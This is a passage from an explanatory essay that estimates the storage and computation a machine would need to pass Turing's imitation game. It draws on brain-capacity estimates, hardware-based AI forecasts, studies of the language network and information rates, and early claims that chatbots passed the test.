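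Storing knowledge compactly can also make it slow to use. Mahoney points out that a language model could in theory fit in the same space as the compressed text, but that the best compressors of the time often used 10 to 50 times as much memory to run at a reasonable speed. If the same ratio applied to Landauer's estimate, a machine would need 10 to 50 billion bits of memory.

Real language models also learn much that no single person knows, because developers train them on text by millions of people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. That is 2,000 times the size calculated above for one adult's memory. Turing's game does not require such knowledge, and a witness that displayed it would reveal that it was a machine. But training a model on everything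 is easier than selecting what one plausible person would know.

A machine might also manage with much less than a billion bits. An adult's memory includes tunes, faces and routes through familiar towns, most of which will never come up in the test. People often say they don't know the answer to a question, too. Suppose an average adult could answer 80% of an interrogator's questions, and a machine could answer 90% of those. In a game of ten questions, the machine would fail to answer about one more than the human. An interrogator would hardly notice, unless that question was about something everybody knows.

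## How much does the human brain compute?

A machine that did everything a human brain does could also hold a conversation, so the brain's computation should be enough for Turing's test. Published estimates of that computation range from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. Researchers disagree about how the brain works, and they often count different things.

### What is there to count?

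Nerve cells do not do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain has no rated speed in FLOP/s. A researcher can count physical events, such as signals between nerve cells, or the operations a computer would need to simulate those events, or the operations it would need to do the same tasks by any method. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of nerve signals, and simulating those signals would probably take even more operations, but a computer that just does the multiplication needs only one operation.

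The result of Turing's game depends only on what the witness types, so the relevant figure is the smallest number of operations that produces good enough answers. Nobody can measure that number directly in a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might find a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, but a better design could need fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

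Carlsmith, a philosopher, investigated the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do anything the brain can do, given the right software and plenty of memory. His answer covers vision, movement and learning as well as conversation.

### How much can it store?

Von Neumann made the most extravagant of the well-known memory estimates in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He assumed that each of 10<sup>10</sup> nerve cells takes in about 14 bits a second, and that the brain forgets nothing in a life of sixty years, or about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds:

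14 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits

This calculation treats every signal as new information that the brain has to keep. But nerve cells mostly respond to other nerve cells, so the calculation counts the same information many times. It also implies that the brain stores 140 billion bits a second, while the people in Landauer's memory experiments retained about two bits a second.

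Later estimates count the places where the brain could store information. Neuroscientists usually assume that much of memory is stored in the strengths of synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, but it is still unclear how finely it can set the strength of each one.

Bartol and colleagues (2015) approached this by measuring synapses in a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Sometimes one cell makes two synapses on the same branch of another cell. The two should have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The differences were small enough for about 26 distinguishable sizes across the whole range, and log<sub>2</sub> 26 is about 4.7 bits. For a human brain, that would mean

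4.7 × (10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

or roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. The high end of the range Turing cited in 1950, 10<sup>15</sup> bits, falls within this one.

The 4.7-bit figure comes from one brain region in one species, and it measures how many settings a synapse might have, not how much information the brain stores in it. Carlsmith lists other estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse, which would reduce the total to between 3 and 30 terabytes, still tens of thousands of times Landauer's billion bits.

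### Counting the signals

The most common way to estimate the brain's processing is to multiply the number of synapses by how often each one receives a signal and by the number of operations counted per signal. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength.

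The simplest model of a spike arriving at a synapse is a single addition, or one FLOP. A real spike's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as a high figure, which leaves some room for the changes in synapses that produce learning.

Carlsmith uses a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second. Many people assume a much higher rate because some nerve cells can fire more than 100 times a second. But spikes take energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body does. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, probably because active cells are easier for experimenters to find.

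Taking a value near the middle of each range gives

3 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP per spike ≈ 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s

or about 10<sup>15</sup>. With all the low values the result is 10<sup>13</sup>, and with all the high ones it is 10<sup>17</sup>. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Resulting FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
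| 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> synapses | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> or 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 0.1 or 1 spike per second | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> or 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1 or 100 FLOP per spike | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> or 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 100 spikes per second | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

Of the three inputs, the value of a spike matters most because it could plausibly vary by a factor of 100. But the last row shows a larger effect, from an assumption that does not appear in the formula. Counting spikes assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. Many brain simulations instead recalculate every synapse at each time step, usually a millisecond, even if it is idle. A synapse that receives a spike every three seconds then needs about 3,000 updates per spike. Carlsmith thinks idle synapses probably need no computation, at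 least when their strengths are not changing, and says that this choice is "doing a lot of work" in his estimate.

The firing rate explains much of the difference between this result and older ones. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10<sup>14</sup> connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom multiplied 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10<sup>17</sup>. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's figure would fall to 10<sup>14</sup> and Bostrom's to about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

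A simulation also has to combine each nerve cell's inputs and compute whether the cell fires. There are about a thousand to ten thousand times fewer cells than synapses, but the simulation may have to check each cell every millisecond, which makes up for the smaller number. A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP for each millisecond of a cell's activity, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of how charged particles crossing the cell's membrane produce a spike, takes about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks probably don't require that much detail.

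Carlsmith doubts that learning or other kinds of signals would add much to the estimate. Hormone-like messengers between cells act slowly and on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as nerve cells but use far less energy. His conclusion is still a guess rather than a measurement, and he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties.

### Scaling up from the eye

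The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided synapses altogether. He started with a part of the nervous system whose job he thought a computer could already do, the retina, and scaled up from there. He had made an estimate of this kind in 1988, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

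100 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec's method has the advantage of counting the operations needed for a task, not the events in the tissue. But the retina does more than Moravec included. It adjusts to an enormous range of light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, and suppresses its signals when the eye jumps. The factor of 100,000 used to scale from the retina to the brain is also doubtful. Moravec gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4, which would reduce the factor to about 4,000. Scaling by the number of synapses would raise it to between 100,000 and a million. Carlsmith found that the choice of scaling measure alone can shift Moravec's answer between 10<sup>12</sup>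 and 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

Newer models of the retina lead to much higher estimates. Two neural networks trained to predict the spikes that the retina's output cells send to the brain use about 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions. Scaling them up gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight, because nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large and because predicting every spike may be harder than doing the retina's job.

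Carlsmith tried the same approach with programs that recognise objects in photographs. One such program needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image, or 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s at ten images a second. It is hard to know what share of the brain does the same work. Carlsmith's guesses led to results between 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and he admitted he had made up the key numbers. He suspected the question might be like asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

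### How detailed would a simulation have to be?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a more demanding goal in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), copying a particular brain so closely that the copy would behave like the original. They estimated how much computation this would take at different levels of detail. A model that averages over groups of nerve cells would need about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and one that simulates individual spikes about 10<sup>18</sup>. Including the brain's chemical reactions raises the estimate to 10<sup>25</sup>, and simulating the random behaviour of single molecules raises it to 10<sup>43</sup>.

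These figures do not show that the brain performs 10<sup>43</sup> useful operations each second. Simulating every molecule in a pocket calculator would also take an astronomical number of operations, even though the calculator only does arithmetic. At an earlier workshop on brain emulation, most participants in an informal poll expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes and chemical reactions. The participants were not a neutral sample, and copying a person is a stricter aim than playing the imitation game, in which Turing's witness has to pass as a human being but not as anyone in particular.

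The estimates are also rough. For the model of individual spikes, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 10 FLOP per synapse at each time step, and 1,000 time steps a second. Carlsmith noticed that these inputs multiply to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second, which does not match their total.

### What physics and wiring can tell us

The brain's energy supply might limit how much it can compute. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist Thomas Landauer), erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

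20 ÷ (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second

An ordinary FLOP erases at least several bits, so a conventional computer with the brain's power supply could not exceed about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. But this is not a strict limit on the compute needed to match the brain, because computation can in theory be done without erasing anything. The experts who persuaded Carlsmith that the limit probably holds relied more on how much energy the brain wastes. A single spike in the cortex releases billions of times the minimum heat needed to erase one bit, so the brain is unlikely to be computing near the physical limit.

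Another approach compares how quickly the brain and computers move information. The research project AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps a second. The supercomputers it examined could do 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step. If the same ratio held in the brain, it would do the equivalent of 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, since computer designers and evolution worked with very different materials. Carlsmith mentions this method mainly to encourage others to develop it.

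### Is each nerve cell a network?

All the lower estimates assume that a nerve cell does something simple, like adding up its inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. Beniaguev and colleagues challenged this in a study released in 2019 and published in 2021. They took a detailed computer model of one type of cell from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. To do this well, they needed a network with seven layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the model cell, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

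Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Replacing each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with such a network would therefore take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, around two million times the middle estimate from counting spikes.

The result is good evidence that this type of cell responds to its inputs in a complicated way, but weaker evidence that the brain needs the complication. Predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could do for us, as with a hurricane that takes a supercomputer to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network would probably be enough. They suggested a more direct test, which is to teach a living cell of this type a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be hard to explain if the cell only added up its inputs.

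Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the project, argued that the extra computation should be small. A nerve cell receives most of its inputs on dendrites, which branch like a tree, and much of the complication comes from branches that process their own inputs before passing on a result. Suppose a cell has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each comparison with a threshold takes ten. A simple cell then needs 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises this only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so the computation grows at most by a factor of about 11. This argument assumes that signals flow only one way down the tree, but in real dendrites some also travel back. It also assumes that the computer updates the branches no more often than the inputs. In a simulation that updates them every millisecond, the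 computation could increase by a factor of 100 or more.

### Or is most of the activity overhead?

Someone who applied the synapse-counting method to a computer chip would get an answer that is far too high. Carlsmith works this out for the V100, a chip that developers used widely for neural networks when he was writing. It has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors, which can switch about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

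2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The chip does about 10<sup>14</sup>, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. A single multiplication takes thousands of transistors, and many others move data or sit idle. Synapses differ from transistors, and nobody knows how large the corresponding error for the brain would be. But the example shows that counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate how much it computes.

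Some evidence suggests that the brain does more computation than its tasks require. Nerve cells are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity, much as a pollster asks many people the same question. About ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of cells. A computer, which makes almost no random errors, might track those variables instead of the individual cells. Carlsmith thought this could reduce the requirement below 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, possibly by a lot, and would have investigated it next with more time.

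Carlsmith found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. These are one careful person's judgements, and he warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscience offers little to check them against. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but at the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

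| Estimate | What it measures | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Instructions to do the brain's tasks, scaled up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Carlsmith | FLOP that would plausibly be enough | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | One calculation per connection, 200 times a second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| AI Impacts | FLOP, judged from the brain's internal communication | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
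| Bostrom | Bits carried by nerve signals | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP to simulate individual spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | FLOP to predict every cell's output | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP to simulate single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

The rows for Moravec and Carlsmith are the most relevant to Turing's game, because they estimate the computation needed to perform tasks rather than to copy brain tissue. They also suggest that Turing was right to worry more about storage than speed. Ten V100 chips would supply 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but storing even one byte per synapse would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 chips.

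### Forecasts from the brain's hardware

Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the early 1970s most researchers did not think hardware was the problem. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and found his machine far too slow even for that. He later wrote, in an exchange with Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), that McCarthy and others had tried to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most of intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second.

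If hardware is the obstacle to human-level machine intelligence, one can predict when machines will reach it from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a graph of falling computer prices. Moravec's first prediction was much too early. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and expected the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Twenty years later, the best experimental supercomputers could perform a few trillion instructions a second, which by his own estimate was only a few per cent of the brain's computing power.

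In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec moved the date to the 2020s and said the machines would be cheap. His hardware forecast was good. By 2020 a V100 could do 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and prices have fallen since. In 1999 Kurzweil was more optimistic, expecting $1,000 to buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second by about 2020. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10<sup>13</sup>, so his estimate was too high by a factor of 2,000. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, the final year of his bet with Mitchell Kapor.

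The computer scientist Jim Gray was more cautious about what such comparisons mean. In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, Gray (1999) put the brain at no more than 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of storage and about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That was only about thirty times the power of the largest computers, so he joked that intelligence should be appearing in them "any day now", but he concluded that something fundamental was missing. He thought the software of the time was not on track to pass Turing's test in the next decade, but he expected a machine to pass within fifty years, partly because hardware was approaching the level of simple brains.

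Gray was right about the decade, and language models took only about half of the fifty years. They also passed short versions of the test before Kurzweil's date, though not under the rules of his bet. Bostrom's 1998 forecast was for superhuman intelligence, not for a conversational test. He argued that it would arrive within the first third of the century, which has not yet ended.

These forecasts were more accurate than the brain estimates behind them would suggest, because exponential growth makes the dates insensitive to errors in those estimates. Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 200 times Moravec's. Gray reported that computing power per dollar had been doubling every year since 1985, and at that rate a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years. Even Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000, would span only about thirteen years. Slower growth lengthens these intervals, but a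 forecaster could still badly misjudge how much the brain computes and miss the date by only a decade or two.

The order of events counts against the idea that hardware alone determined when machines could converse like people. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005, and China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> in 2013. Neither could hold a human conversation, because nobody had written or trained a program that could. The economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in 1998 when he asked Moravec whose computers were supposed to set the pace. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson said, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

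Hardware may have mattered more for creating the program than for running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. A computer that can run a program as capable as a brain may therefore take far too long to train one. Moravec, Kurzweil and Gray all compared computers with a brain that had finished learning.

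## How much of the brain's computation does conversation use?

Those estimates cover the whole brain, including the parts used for vision, balance and hand control. A typed conversation tests little of that, so a machine that only converses might need a fraction of the total. Turing thought "the higher types of thinking" used only a very small fraction of the brain's storage. He didn't say the same about its computation, and the two fractions could be very different.

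### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described programs that could understand typed sentences with restricted grammar, obey spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, and check whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. He found the results most disappointing in the things people do most naturally, which he listed as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. Ten years later, his book *Mind Children* stated the contrast in its best-known form: it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

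Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, refined parts of the brain for both. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, arithmetic feels hard because our brains are badly suited to it, not because it takes much computation. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that it could seem plausible that existing computers were powerful enough for reasoning, but "preposterous" that they were powerful enough for sensing, since the eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

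By Moravec's measure, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 1/30 of the brain's computing power, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But the power a chess machine needs depends heavily on its program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a strong tournament on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Deep Blue's computing power is therefore weak evidence of how much computation chess requires, and even weaker evidence of how much of his brain Kasparov used to play.

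The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because a skill's age suggests how well evolution has refined it rather than how much computation it takes. Evolution has had a very long time to make seeing efficient, while a recent skill like reasoning might use the brain wastefully.

Conversation is also much less like chess than Turing's examples suggest. An interrogator can ask whether a bicycle would fit in a refrigerator. Answering takes common sense, which Moravec listed with seeing and hearing as a hard problem. In his exchange with Hanson, he said that intuitive intelligence needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" (Hanson and Moravec). One terabyte is 8,000 times Turing's billion bits. So although Moravec's paradox is a good reason to expect formal reasoning to need little computation, it doesn't give us much reason to expect the same of conversation.

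### Neurons, synapses and square centimetres

The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps coordinate movement. Only 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of what we call thinking depends on the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

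These figures are less certain than their popularity suggests. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* points out that the total comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be between 61 and 99 billion.

If every neuron did the same amount of work, the cerebellum would do 80% of the brain's computing. But the estimates based on nerve signals count synapses, and by that measure the cerebellum is small. Nearly all its neurons are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, which makes 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> synapses. It also has about 15 million much larger Purkinje cells, with up to 200,000 inputs each:

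15 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 200,000 = 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> synapses

Together, these are only about 3% of 10<sup>14</sup>, the low estimate for the whole brain. The cerebellum's share is therefore 80% or 3%, depending on what is counted. Since the 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s estimate is based on synapses, the rest of this calculation treats the cortex as doing nearly all the computation.

Vision takes up more of the cortex than any other sense. In maps by the neuroscientist David Van Essen, it covers a little over a quarter of the cortical surface in humans and about half in macaque monkeys. Hearing, touch and the control of movement take up roughly another fifth in humans. That leaves about half the human cortex for everything else, including language, memory, planning and understanding other people. Turing was right that vision uses a large part of the brain, but it does not take up most of the human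 cortex.

The part that specialises in language is much smaller. Evelina Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology locates it by scanning people while they read sentences and strings of made-up words, then finding the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) maps these areas in more than 800 people. They lie mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, and their exact position varies from person to person.

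A later study, *The Extended Language Network*, counted how many areas of three standard brain maps contain language-selective regions. It found them in 20 of 72 areas on one map, 42 of 96 on another and 95 of 380 on the third. That is between 25% and 44% of the areas, but each region is only part of its area. The researchers picked out the tenth of each person's measurements that responded most strongly to language. If the regions fill a tenth of each area, and the areas are of average size, the network covers

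0.1 × (25% to 44%) ≈ 2.5% to 4.4%

of the cortex. The tenth is the researchers' choice, so a looser cut-off would give a larger network.

### What a brain scan can show

These scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Active nerve tissue draws more blood, so the changes show roughly where activity rises and falls. Each point in a typical scan is a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The scanner can't measure how many signals they send, let alone how many operations a computer would need to do the same job.

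An fMRI study also usually compares two tasks, and the activity they share cancels out. Reading sentences and reading made-up words both require seeing letters, staying awake and paying attention, so a map of the language network made by comparing them shows only the activity specific to language and leaves out the rest of what a reader needs.

Measuring the brain's energy use does not show how much of its computation a conversation uses. Cook (2026) notes in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that solving mental problems raises the brain's energy demand only marginally. But the brain is always active, and some of its constant activity may be essential to a conversation even though it doesn't increase when one begins. Thinking could therefore use a larger share of the brain's computation than the few per cent suggested by the rise in energy demand.

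### Conversing with less brain

Scans can show that a region is active during conversation, but not that conversation needs it. People who lack the region are better evidence.

In 2014 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked alone until she was seven, and her speech was still slurred, but she understood language and had no trouble finding words. The slurring would not show over a teleprinter. Her case suggests that a person can converse without the 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum.

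Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone this operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. Their language was intact. Fedorenko's group has studied a woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe, where much of the language network normally lies. Her language is normal and depends on the right side of her brain.

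One hemisphere can therefore be enough to learn to converse, even though it also handles vision, hearing and movement. But these people lost the tissue early, when the rest of the brain could still reorganise. An adult who suffers the same damage on the left usually loses much of their language, so these cases don't show that half of an adult's cortex is idle during a conversation.

Damage to the language network can leave reasoning intact. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could do subtraction and division, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets. Earlier, Varley and Michael Siegal had described a man with severe aphasia who could still reason about causes and about what other people believed.

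These patients would fail Turing's test because they could not write the answers, but they show that a good witness needs more than the language network. Turing's sample questions included a sum and a chess problem, which other parts of the brain solve. Scans also show that the language network hardly responds when people do arithmetic or read computer code. The estimate of 2.5% to 4.4% of cortex therefore covers handling language but not working out what to say.

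### Ten bits a second

Another approach is to ask how much information passes through a person. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits per second for almost any task. They counted only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, the choice of key counts, but the force of the keystroke doesn't. A very good typist produces two words a second, and English carries about one bit per character:

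2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

To check that the fingers were not the bottleneck, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" looks at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so a solver who has memorised one has taken in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
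| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for speech is high partly because it counts sounds without removing all the redundancy. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words.

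The senses take in far more information. Each colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so six million of them can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain discards all but about one bit in a hundred million. Much of the reduction happens early. *The restless brain* estimates that only a million bits per second leave the eye and 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries up to 100 million bits per second out of the eye, a hundred times as much.

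The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 bits a second omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, the kind that matter for a typed game. His objection fits Moravec's view, since it implies that moving the body requires processing much more information than deciding what to say.

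Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers already share a language, a history and a situation. The measure counts only the small amount that the sentence adds. Jiang also notes that people may have a faster stream of thought that never reaches their behaviour, though its size is still unknown.

Conversation could need a lot of computation even though its information rate is low. The answer to whether a 200-digit number is prime is a single bit, but working it out by hand could take a lifetime. Similarly, a witness might do an enormous amount of computation to choose one good word.

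Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the brain uses so many neurons to make decisions so slowly. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, while a simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000. Meister suggested in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the extra neurons might let people switch rapidly between tasks, each of which needs a different 10 bits. This may well apply to conversation, in which people alternate between listening, thinking and talking every few moments. Laboratory tasks that repeat one simple choice would not reveal this role for the extra neurons because they don't require such switching.

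The rate is more informative about storage, which was Turing's subject. A person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, less than 0.01% of the 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> that the brain's synapses might hold. Turing's "very small fraction" therefore looks right for storage, but he was probably wrong that visual impressions fill the rest. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second during the flight.

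### A rough range

The anatomy and the medical cases suggest a range for the share of the brain's computation that conversation uses. Multiplying that range by the middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain gives the following figures.

| What conversation is assumed to need | Share of the brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| The language network alone | 3% | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| One hemisphere without its sensory and motor areas | 25% | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
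| One whole hemisphere | 50% | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The first row is probably too low for an ordinary brain, because it leaves out reasoning and most knowledge of the world. The last is probably too high, because it includes seeing and moving. A share of 10% to 25% seems more likely, which is a minority of the brain's computation but not the very small fraction that Turing had in mind for storage. At 10%, five minutes of conversation would take

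10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × 300 seconds = 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP

This inference is weak because it assumes that computation is spread evenly over the cortex and that a region's size shows how much of its work a conversation needs. The whole-brain figure is even less certain than the share. With Carlsmith's full range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the estimate for conversation runs from 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Machines may need far fewer operations than the brain for the same task, so the bottom of that range is not a minimum for them.

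## Have machines met the standard?

Estimates based on the brain can only suggest how much computation a conversation needs. A machine that passes the test is better evidence, because its makers know what hardware it runs on. For most of the test's history, no machine passed, although people sometimes claimed that one had.

ELIZA impressed many people who typed to it in the 1960s, but they were not comparing it with a hidden human. The Loebner competition put chatbots before expert judges for about thirty years, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that no entry ever passed. The best-known claim of success is the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (June 2014), which announced that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was the first to pass. Imperial College London's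 *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that it fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats.

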